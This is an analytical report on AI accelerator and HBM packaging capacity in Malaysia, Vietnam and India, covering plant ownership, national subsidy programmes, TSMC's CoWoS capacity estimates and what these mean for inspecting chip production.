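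The main Malaysian companies also do ordinary assembly, or advanced packaging of a different kind. Inari Amertron, which has most of its plants in Penang, makes optical components and radio modules for phones. Its largest customer is the American chip designer Broadcom. Carsem, in Ipoh, belongs to the Malaysian group MPI and packages power and car chips, mostly on metal frames rather than substrates. Unisem, also based in Ipoh, does similar work and makes wafer-level packages. To package accelerators, each of these companies would have to buy a new packaging line, learn to run it and persuade a chip designer to risk costly processors and memory on it.

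### What Malaysia's strategy has changed

Malaysia's National Semiconductor Strategy, launched in May 2024, promised at least RM25 billion (then about $5.3 billion) in public support and set a target of RM500 billion in investment. The first phase is meant to move existing assembly companies into advanced packaging and attract more foreign manufacturers. The government then wants at least ten Malaysian companies in chip design and advanced packaging with annual revenues of RM1 billion or more. It also plans to train 60,000 engineers.

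It is hard to credit the strategy with the results in packaging. InvestPenang presents Intel's plant as an example of national policy and company plans working together, but Intel made its pledge more than two years before the strategy existed. ASE's expansion also predates the strategy. The RM860 million that Anwar announced in December 2025 came after it, and he attributed the investment to confidence in Malaysia's long-term plans, but it is less than 0.2% of the investment target. Even the RM12 billion that Intel has spent on infrastructure would be only 2.4% of the target.

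In March 2025 Malaysia agreed to pay the British firm Arm $250 million over ten years for chip designs and training. SEMI (2026) lists local design and intellectual property, along with advanced packaging, among the industry's main aims for the year. Andrew Goh, who runs the Southeast Asian business of the American toolmaker Lam Research, told Tech Wire Asia (2026) that it was too early for Malaysia to aim at making advanced wafers and that its two fabs both made older types of chip. The outlet concluded from the interview that Malaysia's real opportunity was in the middle of the supply chain, including advanced packaging, and that it had little time left to take it.

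American policy could also slow the expansion. Evertiq reported that the Trump administration was urging American companies to expand at home, and that Malaysia feared losing tariff exemptions on its chip exports. Malaysia's one accelerator-grade project belongs to Intel, an American company, so decisions in Washington and at Intel's headquarters probably affect the project more than the strategy does. Intel's freeze in early 2025, for example, came less than a year after the strategy began.

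### Chinese-owned plants

The Penang plant that packages processors for the American chip designer AMD is the hardest in the region to classify, because it is in Malaysia, has a Chinese majority owner with some state backing, and works mainly for an American customer. In 2016 AMD sold 85% of its packaging and test operations in Penang and in Suzhou, China, to the Chinese OSAT now called Tongfu, and kept the rest. China's national semiconductor investment fund has been among Tongfu's shareholders.

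Tongfu's plant packages and tests AMD's processors for personal computers and servers. The server processors contain several chiplets on an ordinary substrate, so the plant has experience with large packages but not with chip-on-wafer assembly. For AMD's accelerators, TSMC joins the processor dies to the high-bandwidth memory in Taiwan. A Tongfu plant could do later steps, such as final testing, on the modules TSMC has assembled.

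Tongfu has reasons to want the more difficult work of packaging accelerators, since AMD provides about half of its revenue and accelerators are a growing part of AMD's business. But AMD may have to refuse, according to investment analysts cited by 聯合新聞網. They say that American and allied export controls oblige AI chip designers to use approved packaging companies, and that the largest designers have concentrated their orders on firms without Chinese ties. If they are right, the plant's ownership makes it unlikely to package accelerators while those controls last, even if its staff become skilled enough to do so.

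The three governments would each control something that inspectors needed. Malaysia could let them into the building. China has authority over the parent company and could help or hinder access to the company's records. The United States can restrict what AMD sends to the plant, and inspectors could check the plant's records against AMD's own orders. None of this matters much for desktop processors. If Tongfu added a chip-on-wafer (CoW) line in Penang, the new capacity would be counted under Malaysia by territory but under China by ownership.

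Two other plants pose milder versions of the problem. The Chinese OSAT HT-Tech took control of Unisem, one of Malaysia's best-known packaging companies, in 2019, but Unisem's products are very different from accelerators. JCET, the largest Chinese OSAT, has owned a Singapore plant since it bought STATS ChipPAC in 2015. That plant is known for fan-out packaging, so some of its equipment would suit CoWoS, but it would need a customer willing to supply it with HBM.

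The table gives the position in late 2026. "Volume" describes each plant's existing products, whatever they are.

| Plant | Owner | Main products | Stage | Accelerators or HBM? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel PG18, Penang | Intel (US) | EMIB and Foveros Direct packages | First phase starting; $2.7 billion of equipment due in 2027–28 | Designed to package accelerators; no confirmed volume |
| Micron, Singapore | Micron (US) | HBM stacks | Start planned for 2026, larger contribution in 2027 | Stacks HBM; does not package accelerators |
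| ASE, Penang | ASE (Taiwan) | Power chips, image sensors and other packages | Volume; expanding | No, but ASE has the skills in Taiwan |
| Chipbond, Penang | Chipbond (Taiwan) | Bumping, wafer-level packages, testing | Opened; customer qualification due early 2026 | No |
| Tongfu–AMD, Penang | Tongfu (China) 85%, AMD (US) 15% | AMD processors for PCs and servers | Volume | Could finish or test accelerators, but not join processors to HBM |
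| Unisem, Ipoh | HT-Tech (China) controls it | Metal-frame and wafer-level packages | Volume | No |
| JCET, Singapore | JCET (China) | Fan-out and wafer-level packages, testing | Volume | No, but some equipment is suitable |
| Inari Amertron, Penang | Inari (Malaysia) | Radio modules, optical components | Volume | No |
| Carsem, Ipoh | MPI (Malaysia) | Power and car chips | Volume | No |

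## Vietnam and India

The large new plants in Vietnam and India mostly package phone modules, test ordinary memory, and assemble chips for cars and power supplies. Neither country has a plant comparable to Intel's in Penang. The closest is a small plant planned for the eastern Indian state of Odisha and due to reach full output in August 2030. Companies and politicians in both countries announce very large numbers, in dollars and in chips per day, which can make the plants seem more relevant to AI than they are.

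### Amkor in Bac Ninh

Amkor opened its plant in Bac Ninh, a province next to Hanoi, on 11 October 2023. The company planned to invest $1.6 billion there by 2035, including a $520 million first phase to assemble and test system-in-package modules, according to VietnamPlus' *Amkor Technology inaugurates factory in Bac Ninh province*. These modules are common in phones.

Tri Duc (2025), in *Semiconductor giant Amkor to triple capacity at Vietnam factory*, reported that the plant officially began operating in the third quarter of 2024, well after the ceremony, and earned $13.3 million from exports that year. By then Amkor had decided to bring forward its remaining $1.07 billion investment by 11 years. It applied to raise the plant's maximum output from 1.2 billion to 3.6 billion items a year, and expected the expanded plant to operate stably from October 2025.

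When Amkor applied, the plant was making 420 million items a year, about 12% of the new maximum, according to the environmental impact report covered in Hạ Chi's *Amkor Vietnam to boost chip production to 3.6 billion products* (2025). In April 2026, six months after the planned date, Amkor's chief executive said the plant was still gradually increasing production, as Hai Yen reported in *Amkor eyes further expansion in Bac Ninh province* (2026).

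Amkor gave the authorities weights as well as counts, which helps show what the plant makes. The 420 million items weighed 147 tonnes, or 0.35 grams each. At full capacity, 3.6 billion items would weigh 1,600 tonnes, or 0.44 grams each.

An accelerator package weighs far more than Amkor's average item. The processor dies and memory stacks in an Nvidia B200 cover about 2,570 square millimetres. If they are 0.7 millimetres thick, the silicon alone weighs around 4 grams, 12 times as much as the Amkor average. A copper lid one millimetre thick would add nearly 50 grams to a package as large as TSMC's 70-by-76-millimetre test design.

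The plant's revenue also suggests that it made simple products. If it made 210 million items in the second half of 2024, it earned about 6 cents per item from exports. The true figure was probably higher because production was still growing, but Epoch AI's cost estimates imply that packaging a B200 accelerator costs very roughly $770.

But an average may not reveal a product made in small numbers. Ten thousand accelerators weighing 50 grams each would add only half a tonne to Amkor's 147 tonnes. The planned increase in average weight could include many more. If every other item still weighed 0.35 grams, the extra weight at full capacity would be 340 tonnes, enough for almost 7 million accelerators. Slightly larger phone modules are a much more likely explanation for the increase, but only records for each product could confirm it.

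TrendForce's *Semiconductor Packaging and Testing Capacity Race Intensifies* (2026) claims that Amkor's plant in Vietnam focuses on HBM integration as well as system-in-package modules. The article gives no specific source for this. Tri Duc described the plant's first products as system-in-package modules and memory, so a reference to memory may have been misreported as HBM. Without a named customer or a description of the production line, the claim is weak evidence that Amkor attaches HBM to processors there.

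Amkor could still bring some accelerator work to Bac Ninh. It already does WoS, the final mounting of accelerator modules on substrates, at other sites. TrendForce reports that the plant has a modular layout with 25% of its capacity held in reserve, so that Amkor can rearrange equipment quickly. However, Amkor's ten-year contract with TSMC is for Arizona, and a customer that wanted Amkor to package accelerators would probably consider Arizona first.

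### Other assembly plants in Vietnam

Intel has assembled and tested chips in Ho Chi Minh City since 2010 and has invested about $1.5 billion in the plant, which mainly handles processors and other chips for computers. In 2025 Intel decided to move assembly and test work from Costa Rica to its sites in Vietnam and Malaysia, which gives the Vietnamese plant more of the work it already does. The staff know how to handle expensive processor dies, so the plant is better prepared for accelerator work than a memory plant would be. But Intel has concentrated the expansion of EMIB and Foveros, its advanced packaging technologies, in New Mexico and Penang.

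Hana Micron packages memory in northern Vietnam, and SK hynix is a major customer. In 2024, Hana Micron was investing about $930 million to expand its packaging of older types of memory, partly because customers wanted to move work out of China. SK hynix stacks its HBM in its own plants in South Korea.

FPT, a Vietnamese technology company, began trial operations at a testing and packaging plant in Bac Ninh on 3 November 2026. The plant is designed to handle up to 300 million chips a year, and its first commercial order came from a South Korean partner, according to Tuoi Tre News' *300-million-chip testing plant enters trial operations in Vietnam* (2026). The project matters to Vietnam because foreign companies own the country's other large plants. FPT is new to the industry and is still learning to test and package ordinary chips.

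### Samsung's testing plant in Thai Nguyen

In April 2026, TrendForce relayed a Bloomberg report that Samsung would spend $4 billion on a packaging and testing plant in Thai Nguyen, a province north of Hanoi. The article linked the project to demand from data centres and AI devices. According to Malay Mail's *Samsung plans US$4b Vietnam chip‑testing facility as AI demand surges* (2026), company documents obtained by the news agency AFP two months later showed that the plant would test older types of DRAM and NAND, the ordinary memory chips in phones and computers.

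Samsung's application for an environmental permit is the best evidence of what the plant will do. The company plans to install 1,612 machines, including 712 burn-in chambers, 332 testers, 332 machines that handle chips during testing, and 136 sorters, as Soha reported in *Samsung đưa 1.612 thiết bị mới hoàn toàn vào nhà máy chip* (2026). These four types make up 94% of the total. The remaining machines mark, inspect and pack the chips. The Vietnamese word for packing, *đóng gói*, can also mean packaging a chip, but Soha names no machines for cutting wafers or attaching dies.

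Samsung will package the chips in Cheonan, South Korea, and send them to Thai Nguyen for final testing, according to a Korea Herald report cited in The Tribune's *Samsung affiliates plan USD 9.15 billion semiconductor investment*. The Thai Nguyen plant will therefore add no packaging capacity.

Much of the $4 billion is also uncertain, because about 63% of it is supposed to come from profits that Samsung has yet to earn and reinvest in Vietnam. Samsung expects to start operations on the first floor in November 2027 and on the second in October 2028. It plans a second factory on the site for 2031.

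The project could still affect AI chips indirectly. *'Đại bàng' Samsung tính chuyển dây chuyền chip nhớ từ Hàn Quốc* (Hoàng Nguyễn, 2026) relays a DIGITIMES report that Samsung was considering moving ordinary memory work to Vietnam to make room for HBM in South Korea. Joo Seung-hwan, a professor of manufacturing at Inha University, interpreted the plan the same way in the Korea Herald report and expected Samsung to keep HBM in Cheonan and nearby Onyang. It is unclear how much room the move would free because, according to CafeF's *Báo Hàn Quốc*, the Vietnamese lines might add to Samsung's existing testing capacity instead of replacing some of it.

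Another Samsung company, Samsung Electro-Mechanics, plans to spend $1.85 billion on expanding package substrate production in Thai Nguyen, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Samsung Electro-Mechanics to add $1.85 billion semiconductor investment in Thai Nguyen* (2026). Large processors, including accelerators, need these substrates, and a shortage of them has limited Intel's output. The new capacity is due by June 2030. The company plans to make its most demanding products in Sejong, South Korea, although it already makes some advanced substrates in Vietnam. The investment would give accelerator packaging plants another source of substrates, but the chips would still be packaged elsewhere.

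### Micron's plant at Sanand

India's best-known packaging plant also works on ordinary memory. In June 2023, Micron agreed to build it at Sanand, in the western state of Gujarat, and broke ground that September. Workers had begun installing machines in a pilot facility by February 2024, and commercial production began in February 2026, according to PMINDIA (2026), the Indian prime minister's website.

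Micron's Sanand plant turns DRAM and NAND wafers from the company's factories abroad into finished memory and storage products. Its first shipment was memory modules for Dell laptops made in India. Micron expected to assemble and test tens of millions of chips there in 2026 and hundreds of millions in 2027. Its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, repeated the 2027 target in September (Kumar, *Micron to assemble "hundreds of millions" of memory chips at Sanand*, 2026). *Inside Look at Micron's Newly Opened Sanand Plant* (TrendForce, 2026) cites a Business Standard report that the plant could eventually handle up to 10% of Micron's global output.

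Micron and its government partners invested about $2.75 billion in the project. India's central government reportedly paid half and Gujarat another fifth. If so, Micron's share was about $825 million, and Indian taxpayers covered most of the cost of an American-owned plant.

Micron's press release, reprinted in I-Connect007's *Micron Celebrates Opening of India's First Semiconductor Assembly and Test Facility* (2026), describes the work at its Indian plant as "conventional assembly and test", in contrast to the advanced packaging that Micron plans to do in the United States. This description is credible because Micron was opening a subsidised plant with the prime minister present, and had good reason to make the work sound more sophisticated.

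### The claim that Micron will work on HBM in India

Earlier in February 2026, S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's electronics and IT ministry, said at an AI summit that Micron would also work on HBM, according to India Shipping News' *Micron to start production at Gujarat ATMP facility by Feb-end* (2026). If he meant that Micron would stack HBM at Sanand, India would soon make one of the most important parts of an accelerator.

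Micron has announced nothing for Sanand that supports this reading. In its press release at the opening, Micron described the products as DRAM and NAND, and in September Mehrotra again spoke of memory chips in general. HBM is made from DRAM, so these descriptions do not rule it out. But Micron would probably tell investors if it were starting a new HBM line there, as it did for its plant in Singapore.

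The claim may come from confusion with other products. The South Korean newspaper Chosun Biz, also cited by TrendForce, reported that Sanand would package memory for AI, including stacked GDDR. GDDR is fast memory for graphics processors that sits on the circuit board near the processor, whereas HBM sits inside the processor's package. Sanand is also due to receive a new bonding machine from Hanmi Semiconductor, a South Korean company that makes HBM bonding machines for Micron. The machine draws on Hanmi's experience with HBM but is for GDDR and flash storage.

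Krishnan may also have been talking about engineering. Micron employs more than 7,000 people in India, many of them in design and other technical work, and some could work on HBM even if none is made in the country. His remark was probably true of the company or its engineers, but it is not good evidence of an HBM line at Sanand.

### Tata, CG Semi and Kaynes

Micron's plant is one of 12 projects approved in the first phase of the India Semiconductor Mission, the government's subsidy programme for chipmaking. Five of them, all packaging plants, were in commercial production by September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *PM says India-made chips have started reaching world*. The programme's three wafer fabs are due to start between 2027 and 2029.

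The largest packaging plant belongs to Tata Electronics, part of one of India's biggest business groups. Tata is spending about ₹270 billion (roughly $2.9 billion) on the plant, at Jagiroad in the north-eastern state of Assam. It is designed to package 48 million chips a day. In June 2026 the state's chief minister, Himanta Biswa Sarma, said Assam would export about that many daily from November, according to IANS' *Assam to Export 48 Million Chips Daily from November* (2026).

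That was far too optimistic. In October the plant had finished its first clean room and was running pilot production at partial capacity. Indian Defense News reported in *48 Million Chips A Day* (2026) that commercial production was due to start between December 2026 and January 2027, and that reaching full output could take another one to two years. Sarma had combined the start of exports with a capacity the plant would reach only years later.

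Tata's plant will use wire bonding, flip-chip bonding and a system-in-package process that puts several chips into one package. None of these processes necessarily involves an interposer or HBM, though press reports call them advanced packaging and list AI among the plant's markets. Tata plans to make car modules for the American chip designer Qualcomm, and the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia will be another important customer.

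Tata's target of 48 million chips a day is 17.5 billion a year, nearly five times Amkor's ceiling in Bac Ninh. CG Semi's plant at Sanand is designed for up to 300 million units a year, and Stan (2026), in *India's CG Semi starts chip production in Gujarat*, gives its cost as $870 million. Tata would therefore make 58 times as many chips as CG Semi for a little over three times the money. Tata's packages may be much smaller and simpler on average, or its target may be unrealistic. In either case, the number of chips is a poor measure of how difficult the work is.

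CG Semi is a joint venture between India's CG Power, Japan's Renesas and Thailand's Stars Microelectronics. It began commercial production in July 2026 and packages chips for cars, industry, consumer products and communications. Kaynes Semicon, also at Sanand, began production on 31 March 2026 and can make more than 6.3 million chips a day. Its first products include power modules for the American company Alpha and Omega Semiconductor.

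The other packaging projects are even further from accelerator work. HCL and Foxconn are building a plant near Delhi, due to start in 2027, for chips that control screens. Suchi Semicon and CDIL, which both entered commercial production on 17 September 2026, package simple components such as transistors. ASIP Technologies is developing a plant in Andhra Pradesh for chips in phones, television boxes and cars.

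### Tata's agreement with Intel

In December 2025, Tata also signed a memorandum of understanding with Intel, which can package accelerators. The companies agreed to explore making and packaging Intel products for the Indian market at Tata's plants, and working together on advanced packaging in India.

A memorandum like this is weaker than a pledge of money because either company can easily abandon it. It could lead to flip-chip packaging of ordinary laptop processors, which would suit the lines in Assam, or to EMIB, which would bring Tata much closer to packaging accelerators. Intel has reasons to prefer flip-chip work, since it still has to install most of the equipment in Penang, and sending scarce EMIB substrates to an inexperienced partner would not ease its shortage.

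Tata also announced 16 agreements with suppliers at the SEMICON India conference in September 2026. They include one with Besi, a Dutch maker of die-attach machines, and one with Ajinomoto, a Japanese company whose insulating film is used in high-end substrates. The New Indian Express' *Tata Electronics’ Dholera fab, Assam packaging plant on track* (2026) lists them with suppliers of gases, chemicals and buildings. Both companies sell to plants that package accelerators, but Besi also supplies machines for ordinary assembly. Stronger evidence that Tata plans to package accelerators would be an order for machines that bond large dies to interposers, or a production line reserved for an Intel product that uses EMIB.

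### The 3D Glass Solutions plant in Odisha

Only one of the 12 projects includes packaging that resembles what accelerators require. 3D Glass Solutions, an American company, plans to make 69,600 glass panels, 50 million assembled units and 13,200 "3D heterogeneous integration" modules a year in Odisha. These modules combine or stack different kinds of chips in one package. Hindustan Times lists AI and high-performance computing among their intended uses, along with radar, defence, aerospace and optical chips.

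Glass is promising for large packages because it stays flat and can carry fine wiring. If the plant can join several large dies on glass with few failures, it will have some of the capabilities needed to package accelerators. It would still need HBM and a chip designer willing to supply processor dies.

But the Odisha plant is planned to make only 13,200 modules a year. Even if every one were an accelerator the size of a B200, a CoWoS line running 1,000 interposer wafers per month would make more in a month, since 13,200 would take about 825 wafers. Small batches of expensive modules would suit defence or radar customers better than a cloud company buying hundreds of thousands of accelerators.

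The company expects to start commercial production by August 2028 and reach full volume by August 2030. A delay of only a few months would push full volume past the end of 2030.

### What the subsidies pay for

India's first round of chip subsidies was generous but didn't favour accelerator packaging. The second round, Semicon 2.0, has a budget of ₹1.275 trillion (about $13 billion). The cabinet approved it on 15 July 2026, and the government published the rules at the end of August, according to Outlook Business's *Govt Notifies ₹1,27,500-Crore Semicon 2.0* (2026).

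The new rules cover 35% of capital costs for advanced packaging and 25% for older kinds. An applicant must invest at least ₹10 billion (about $105 million) and have annual revenue of at least ₹2 billion. For a project of the minimum size, choosing advanced packaging would increase the subsidy by about $10 million.

That difference may not steer companies towards accelerators, because the advanced category is broad. According to Business Standard's *Govt notifies ₹1.27 trillion Semicon 2.0, offers 40% fab capex support*, it includes 2.5D packaging, where chips sit side by side on an interposer, and 3D packaging, where they are stacked. It also includes wafer-level chip-scale packaging, which Chipbond does in Penang for small chips, so a company can get the higher rate without using an interposer. Wafer-level packages would be the safer choice because they have more potential customers and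 put cheaper parts at risk.

India could afford to subsidise a large accelerator plant if a company proposed one. At a subsidy rate of 35%, a project as expensive as Intel's $5.6 billion plant in Penang would receive about $2 billion, or 15% of the whole Semicon 2.0 budget. That would be a lot to commit to a single factory, but the government supported Micron's plant at a higher rate. Money is probably a smaller obstacle than finding a company with the technology and customers to build such a plant in India.

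### Finding repeat customers

Indian plants have struggled to find customers even for ordinary packaging. Thomas (2026) reports in *India's chip plants face harder test* that early orders have come mainly from partners that already had products and buyers. Micron ships its own memory from Sanand, and CG Semi packages chips for Renesas, which owns 6.8% of the joint venture. Such orders give new plants work but don't show that independent customers would choose them.

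Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, told Thomas that the deciding factor was "who can approve Indian output". A phone or appliance maker in India may need millions of chips, but it often buys them from a foreign chip company, which chooses the packaging plant. That company has to test the product and the production line before it can switch plants. Car companies take longer than most because they want extensive evidence that a component will last.

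Local demand is also developing slowly. A senior executive close to Tata's packaging business told Mint (*In absence of sovereign buyers, Indian chip firms find clients*) that most large chip users have long-term contracts with foreign suppliers. They don't break these contracts just because a new plant has opened. Government orders are too small or too few to fill the gap, so Tata and others are looking for customers abroad.

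The problem would be much harder for accelerators. Only a handful of companies design them in large numbers, and each would have to trust an inexperienced plant with costly parts. Danish Faruqui, chief executive of the consultancy Fab Economics, told Thomas that India's first plants were better suited to chips for cars, appliances, industrial machines and smart meters than to AI accelerators.

Recent projects in India give some reason to expect faster progress. Micron's plant went from groundbreaking to commercial production in about two and a half years, and five packaging plants started in India within seven months. Engineers and suppliers who gain experience there could later work on harder products. But Micron chose ordinary memory and brought its own designs, wafers and customers. An Indian company entering accelerator packaging would have to get designs and wafers from other companies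 and find customers.

### Who could package accelerators by 2030

None of these plants is likely to package AI accelerators in volume by 2030. The Odisha plant is the only one whose published plans include similar work, and it might make small batches if it keeps to its timetable. Amkor's plant in Bac Ninh is more likely to handle large volumes, because Amkor already finishes accelerators elsewhere and could install a WoS line there. Processors would still have to be joined to HBM at another plant before the WoS line could finish the accelerators.

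Tata is a more distant possibility. It has money, government support and an agreement with Intel, but it was still starting up its ordinary lines in late 2026. Even if Intel decided in 2027 to bring EMIB to Assam, Tata would have to install the machines, find substrates and qualify the line within three years. Micron already has the process for stacking HBM, so it could bring that to Sanand more easily than Tata could package a whole accelerator, but this would only add a source of memory stacks.

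The table gives the position of the main plants in late 2026.

| Plant | Owner | Main products | Stage | Accelerators or HBM? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amkor, Bac Ninh | Amkor (US) | System-in-package modules, memory | Volume; still increasing output | No confirmed work; owner does WoS elsewhere |
| Intel, Ho Chi Minh City | Intel (US) | Processors and other computer chips | Volume | No, but experienced with costly processors |
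| Hana Micron, northern Vietnam | Hana Micron (South Korea) | Ordinary memory | Volume; expanding | No |
| Samsung, Thai Nguyen | Samsung (South Korea) | Testing of packaged DRAM and NAND | Start planned for November 2027 | No; might free space for HBM in South Korea |
| FPT, Bac Ninh | FPT (Vietnam) | Testing and packaging of ordinary chips | Trial operation | No |
| Micron, Sanand | Micron (US) | DRAM and NAND products | Commercial production; output due to rise sharply in 2027 | No HBM line announced |
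| Tata, Jagiroad | Tata (India) | Car modules, wire-bond and flip-chip packages | Pilot production | No; only an exploratory agreement with Intel |
| CG Semi, Sanand | CG Power (India), Renesas (Japan), Stars (Thailand) | Car, industrial and consumer chips | Early commercial production | No |
| Kaynes, Sanand | Kaynes (India) | Power modules and other packages | Early commercial production | No |
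| 3D Glass Solutions, Odisha | 3D Glass Solutions (US) | Glass panels, assembled units, 3D modules | Planned; start due by August 2028, full volume by August 2030 | Possibly small batches |

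## Where AI accelerators are packaged now

TSMC packages most of the world's AI accelerators, and does nearly all of this work in Taiwan. Its exact share is harder to establish, partly because accelerator packaging can spread in four ways.

Packaging can spread over more sites, firms, territories or owners. Sites are the separate plants that inspectors would have to visit. Firms run the lines and keep the records. The government of each territory decides who may enter a plant there. Owners are the parent companies that control the firms and answer to governments of their own.

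One kind of dispersal can happen without the others. If TSMC opens another plant in Taiwan, it adds a site but no firm, territory or owner. If TSMC outsources work to ASE, that adds a firm, but the work may stay in Taiwan. Splitting the work between ASE and SPIL adds two firms but only one owner, because SPIL belongs to ASE. Intel's plant in Penang adds a territory but no firm or owner. A plant can also change owners without moving, as AMD's assembly plant in Penang did when Tongfu bought most of it in 2016.

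### How much TSMC can package

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity. In May 2026 it said the capacity would grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, according to TrendForce. That is at least a 19-fold increase in five years, but TSMC did not give the starting figure. In October its finance chief, Wendell Huang, said demand was still strong and TSMC would work with customers to provide enough capacity, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*.

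Analysts therefore have to infer the number, often from information that comes from TSMC's equipment suppliers. TSMC tells these suppliers its needs a year or more ahead, and unnamed sources pass the information to the Taiwanese press. Others work backwards from the number of accelerators that Nvidia and its competitors sell.

Epoch AI uses published estimates that capacity was 13,000–16,000 wafers per month at the end of 2023. Its range rises to 35,000–40,000 at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, an almost fivefold increase in two years. But TrendForce's *TSMC’s CoWoS-L/ S Reportedly Fully Booked, OSAT Partners Step up* (2025) put capacity at 75,000–80,000 in December 2025.

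Estimates for the end of 2026 vary much more. In mid-2025 DIGITIMES forecast 88,000 wafers per month and said a shortage was unlikely. By December the research firm Counterpoint expected 100,000, according to Asia Business Daily's *CoWoS Packaging Demand Surges*. Zeng (2026) reported in March that TSMC had raised its target to 125,000. In June, TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) gave 120,000–140,000, with another 50,000–60,000 from OSATs.

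| End of year | Lowest estimate (wafers per month) | Highest estimate (wafers per month) | Highest above lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000 | 16,000 | 23% |
| 2024 | 35,000 | 40,000 | 14% |
| 2025 | 65,000 | 80,000 | 23% |
| 2026 | 88,000 | 140,000 | 59% |

The lowest figure for 2026 now looks too low. In July 2026 TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). According to TrendForce, Nvidia had reportedly reserved 800,000 to 850,000 wafers for the year. If capacity grew only as fast as DIGITIMES expected, TSMC could process about 950,000 wafers in 2026, and Nvidia would take 84–90% of them. That would leave very little for Google, AMD and Amazon, which together used more than a quarter of capacity in 2025. If capacity instead rose steadily from 70,000 to 135,000 wafers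 a month, the total for the year would be about 1.2 million and Nvidia's share about two-thirds.

Even the latest estimates of TSMC's CoWoS capacity disagree. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* relayed a figure of just over 106,000 wafers per month for 2026, while Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs* relayed one of more than 130,000. They could both be right if the first is an average for the year and the second a year-end level. Capacity that rose steadily to about 140,000 by the end of 2026 would have averaged about 106,000 over the year. News reports often don't specify which of the two a figure is, or whether it covers installed or planned capacity.

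Agreement between reports also does not show that a figure is right, because many of them repeat the same few sources. Forecasts are hard to check even afterwards. In 2024 the hardware site TechPowerUp relayed a forecast of 80,000 wafers per month for 2025. Judged against later estimates, it was anywhere from accurate to 23% too high.

The difference between 106,000 and 130,000 wafers per month is enough for about 380,000 accelerators a month the size of Nvidia's B200. Public estimates can show that TSMC dominates accelerator packaging, but they are much too rough to show whether a large shipment of chips is missing. Inspectors would need TSMC's own records for that.

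### What the capacity is used for

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used about 87% of the world's CoWoS capacity in 2025, about 90% of the HBM supply by value, and about 10% of advanced logic dies, the processor dies made with the newest manufacturing processes. An earlier version of the research put these shares at more than 90%, more than 90% and about 12%.

Epoch AI first estimates from company revenues how many accelerators of each type the four companies sold. It then adds chips that had used packaging capacity but had not been sold. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200 accelerators in stock at the end of 2025, and American export restrictions had left it with another 600,000 to 700,000 H20s, a model made for China.

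Epoch AI then assigns the chips to the period when TSMC packaged them, which it assumes was about eight weeks before their sale. It divides the number of chips by the number of packages per wafer, with an allowance for failures, to get the number of CoWoS wafers used. It divides that by TSMC's total capacity to get the share of capacity those chips used. To allow for uncertainty in the inputs, it runs the calculation 10,000 times with different values.

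Epoch AI's estimates for individual companies are close to those of other analysts. Epoch AI estimates that AMD used 55,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, and the bank JP Morgan estimates 52,000. The gap is wider for Google's chips, for which Epoch AI estimates 81,000 wafers and JP Morgan 96,000. This is perhaps because the bank's figure includes other customers of Broadcom, which helps Google design its chips.

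The total is less certain because TSMC's capacity comes from the same press estimates as before. If TSMC had reached 80,000 wafers per month by the end of 2025 instead of about 70,000, the four companies' share would fall from 87% to about 79%, still far above their 10% share of advanced logic.

This finding shows how much of TSMC's packaging capacity goes to AI chips, which is useful for choosing where to monitor. It does not show where packaging takes place. Epoch AI's *FAQ* defines CoWoS wafers as those that TSMC produces, so the calculation excludes Intel, Chinese packagers and any OSAT with its own process.

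An inspector at the wafer fabs would have to examine about 3.8 million advanced wafers a year, of which the four AI companies use about 380,000. The rest go into phones, personal computers and other products. Apple alone probably uses more of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers than the four companies combined. The packaging stage handled about 640,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, of which the four companies used about 560,000. An inspector there would have to examine a sixth as many wafers, and nearly nine in ten of them would be for AI accelerators, compared with one in ten at the fabs.

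The true proportion could be higher, because the remaining 13% includes unused capacity and AI chips from companies that Epoch AI does not track, such as Microsoft and Meta. In the first quarter of 2025, when capacity was scarcest, the four companies used an estimated 99% of it.

But CoWoS may become a less reliable sign that a chip is for AI. AMD now uses it for its newest server processors, according to DonanımHaber's *TSMC talebe yetişemiyor*, and DIGITIMES expected an Apple phone processor to compete for some of the same capacity. Meanwhile, AI companies are taking a larger share of advanced logic production as Nvidia's Rubin moves to the 3-nanometre process. AI chips will probably remain easier to find at packaging than at fabrication, but by a smaller margin than in 2025.

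HBM is at least as specific to AI. The four companies used about 97% of the supply in the last quarter of 2025. An inspector who counted HBM stacks would still need to find out which accelerators they went into, and the stacks are built into accelerators at the packaging plant.

### TSMC passes more work to other firms

In August 2026 the South Korean newspaper ETNews reported that TSMC had decided to outsource much more CoW, the half of the process it had mostly kept in-house. The newspaper named ASE as one of the recipients, according to TrendForce. 许 reported in *台积电扩大AI芯片CoW封装外包，产能瓶颈有望缓解* that the OSATs were already ordering machines, some from South Korean suppliers, but that the size of the investment was undisclosed.

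If the report is accurate, TSMC has gone further than Wei suggested in July, when he welcomed other suppliers for the second half of the process. ETNews relied on unnamed sources, but the equipment orders make its account more credible, because an OSAT doing only WoS would have little use for machines that bond chips to interposers.

The coverage does not name the plants that will do the work. According to TrendForce, TSMC chose SPIL's plant in central Taiwan for an earlier, smaller round of CoW outsourcing, and the candidates included no Chinese companies. ASE and SPIL would probably do the new work in Taiwan too, because their experience and existing CoWoS lines are there. The outsourcing would then add firms and perhaps sites, but no new territories. Amkor would be the exception, because it does much of its advanced work in South Korea. Asia Business Daily's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging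 Outsourcing, Boosting Orders for Korean Post-Processing Equipment Makers* mentions Amkor alongside ASE as a company that is investing more.

Chip designers are also trying to get around the shortage. With backing from AMD and others, ASE and SPIL are reportedly building their own CoW lines. The designers would still buy wafers from TSMC but send them straight to ASE or SPIL for the whole packaging process, TrendForce reports. This would split the production records among more companies. When TSMC outsources a step, it probably still tracks the wafers because it is responsible to the customer for the finished product. If the customer sends the wafers to ASE directly, TSMC would know how many wafers it made but might not know how many accelerators they became.

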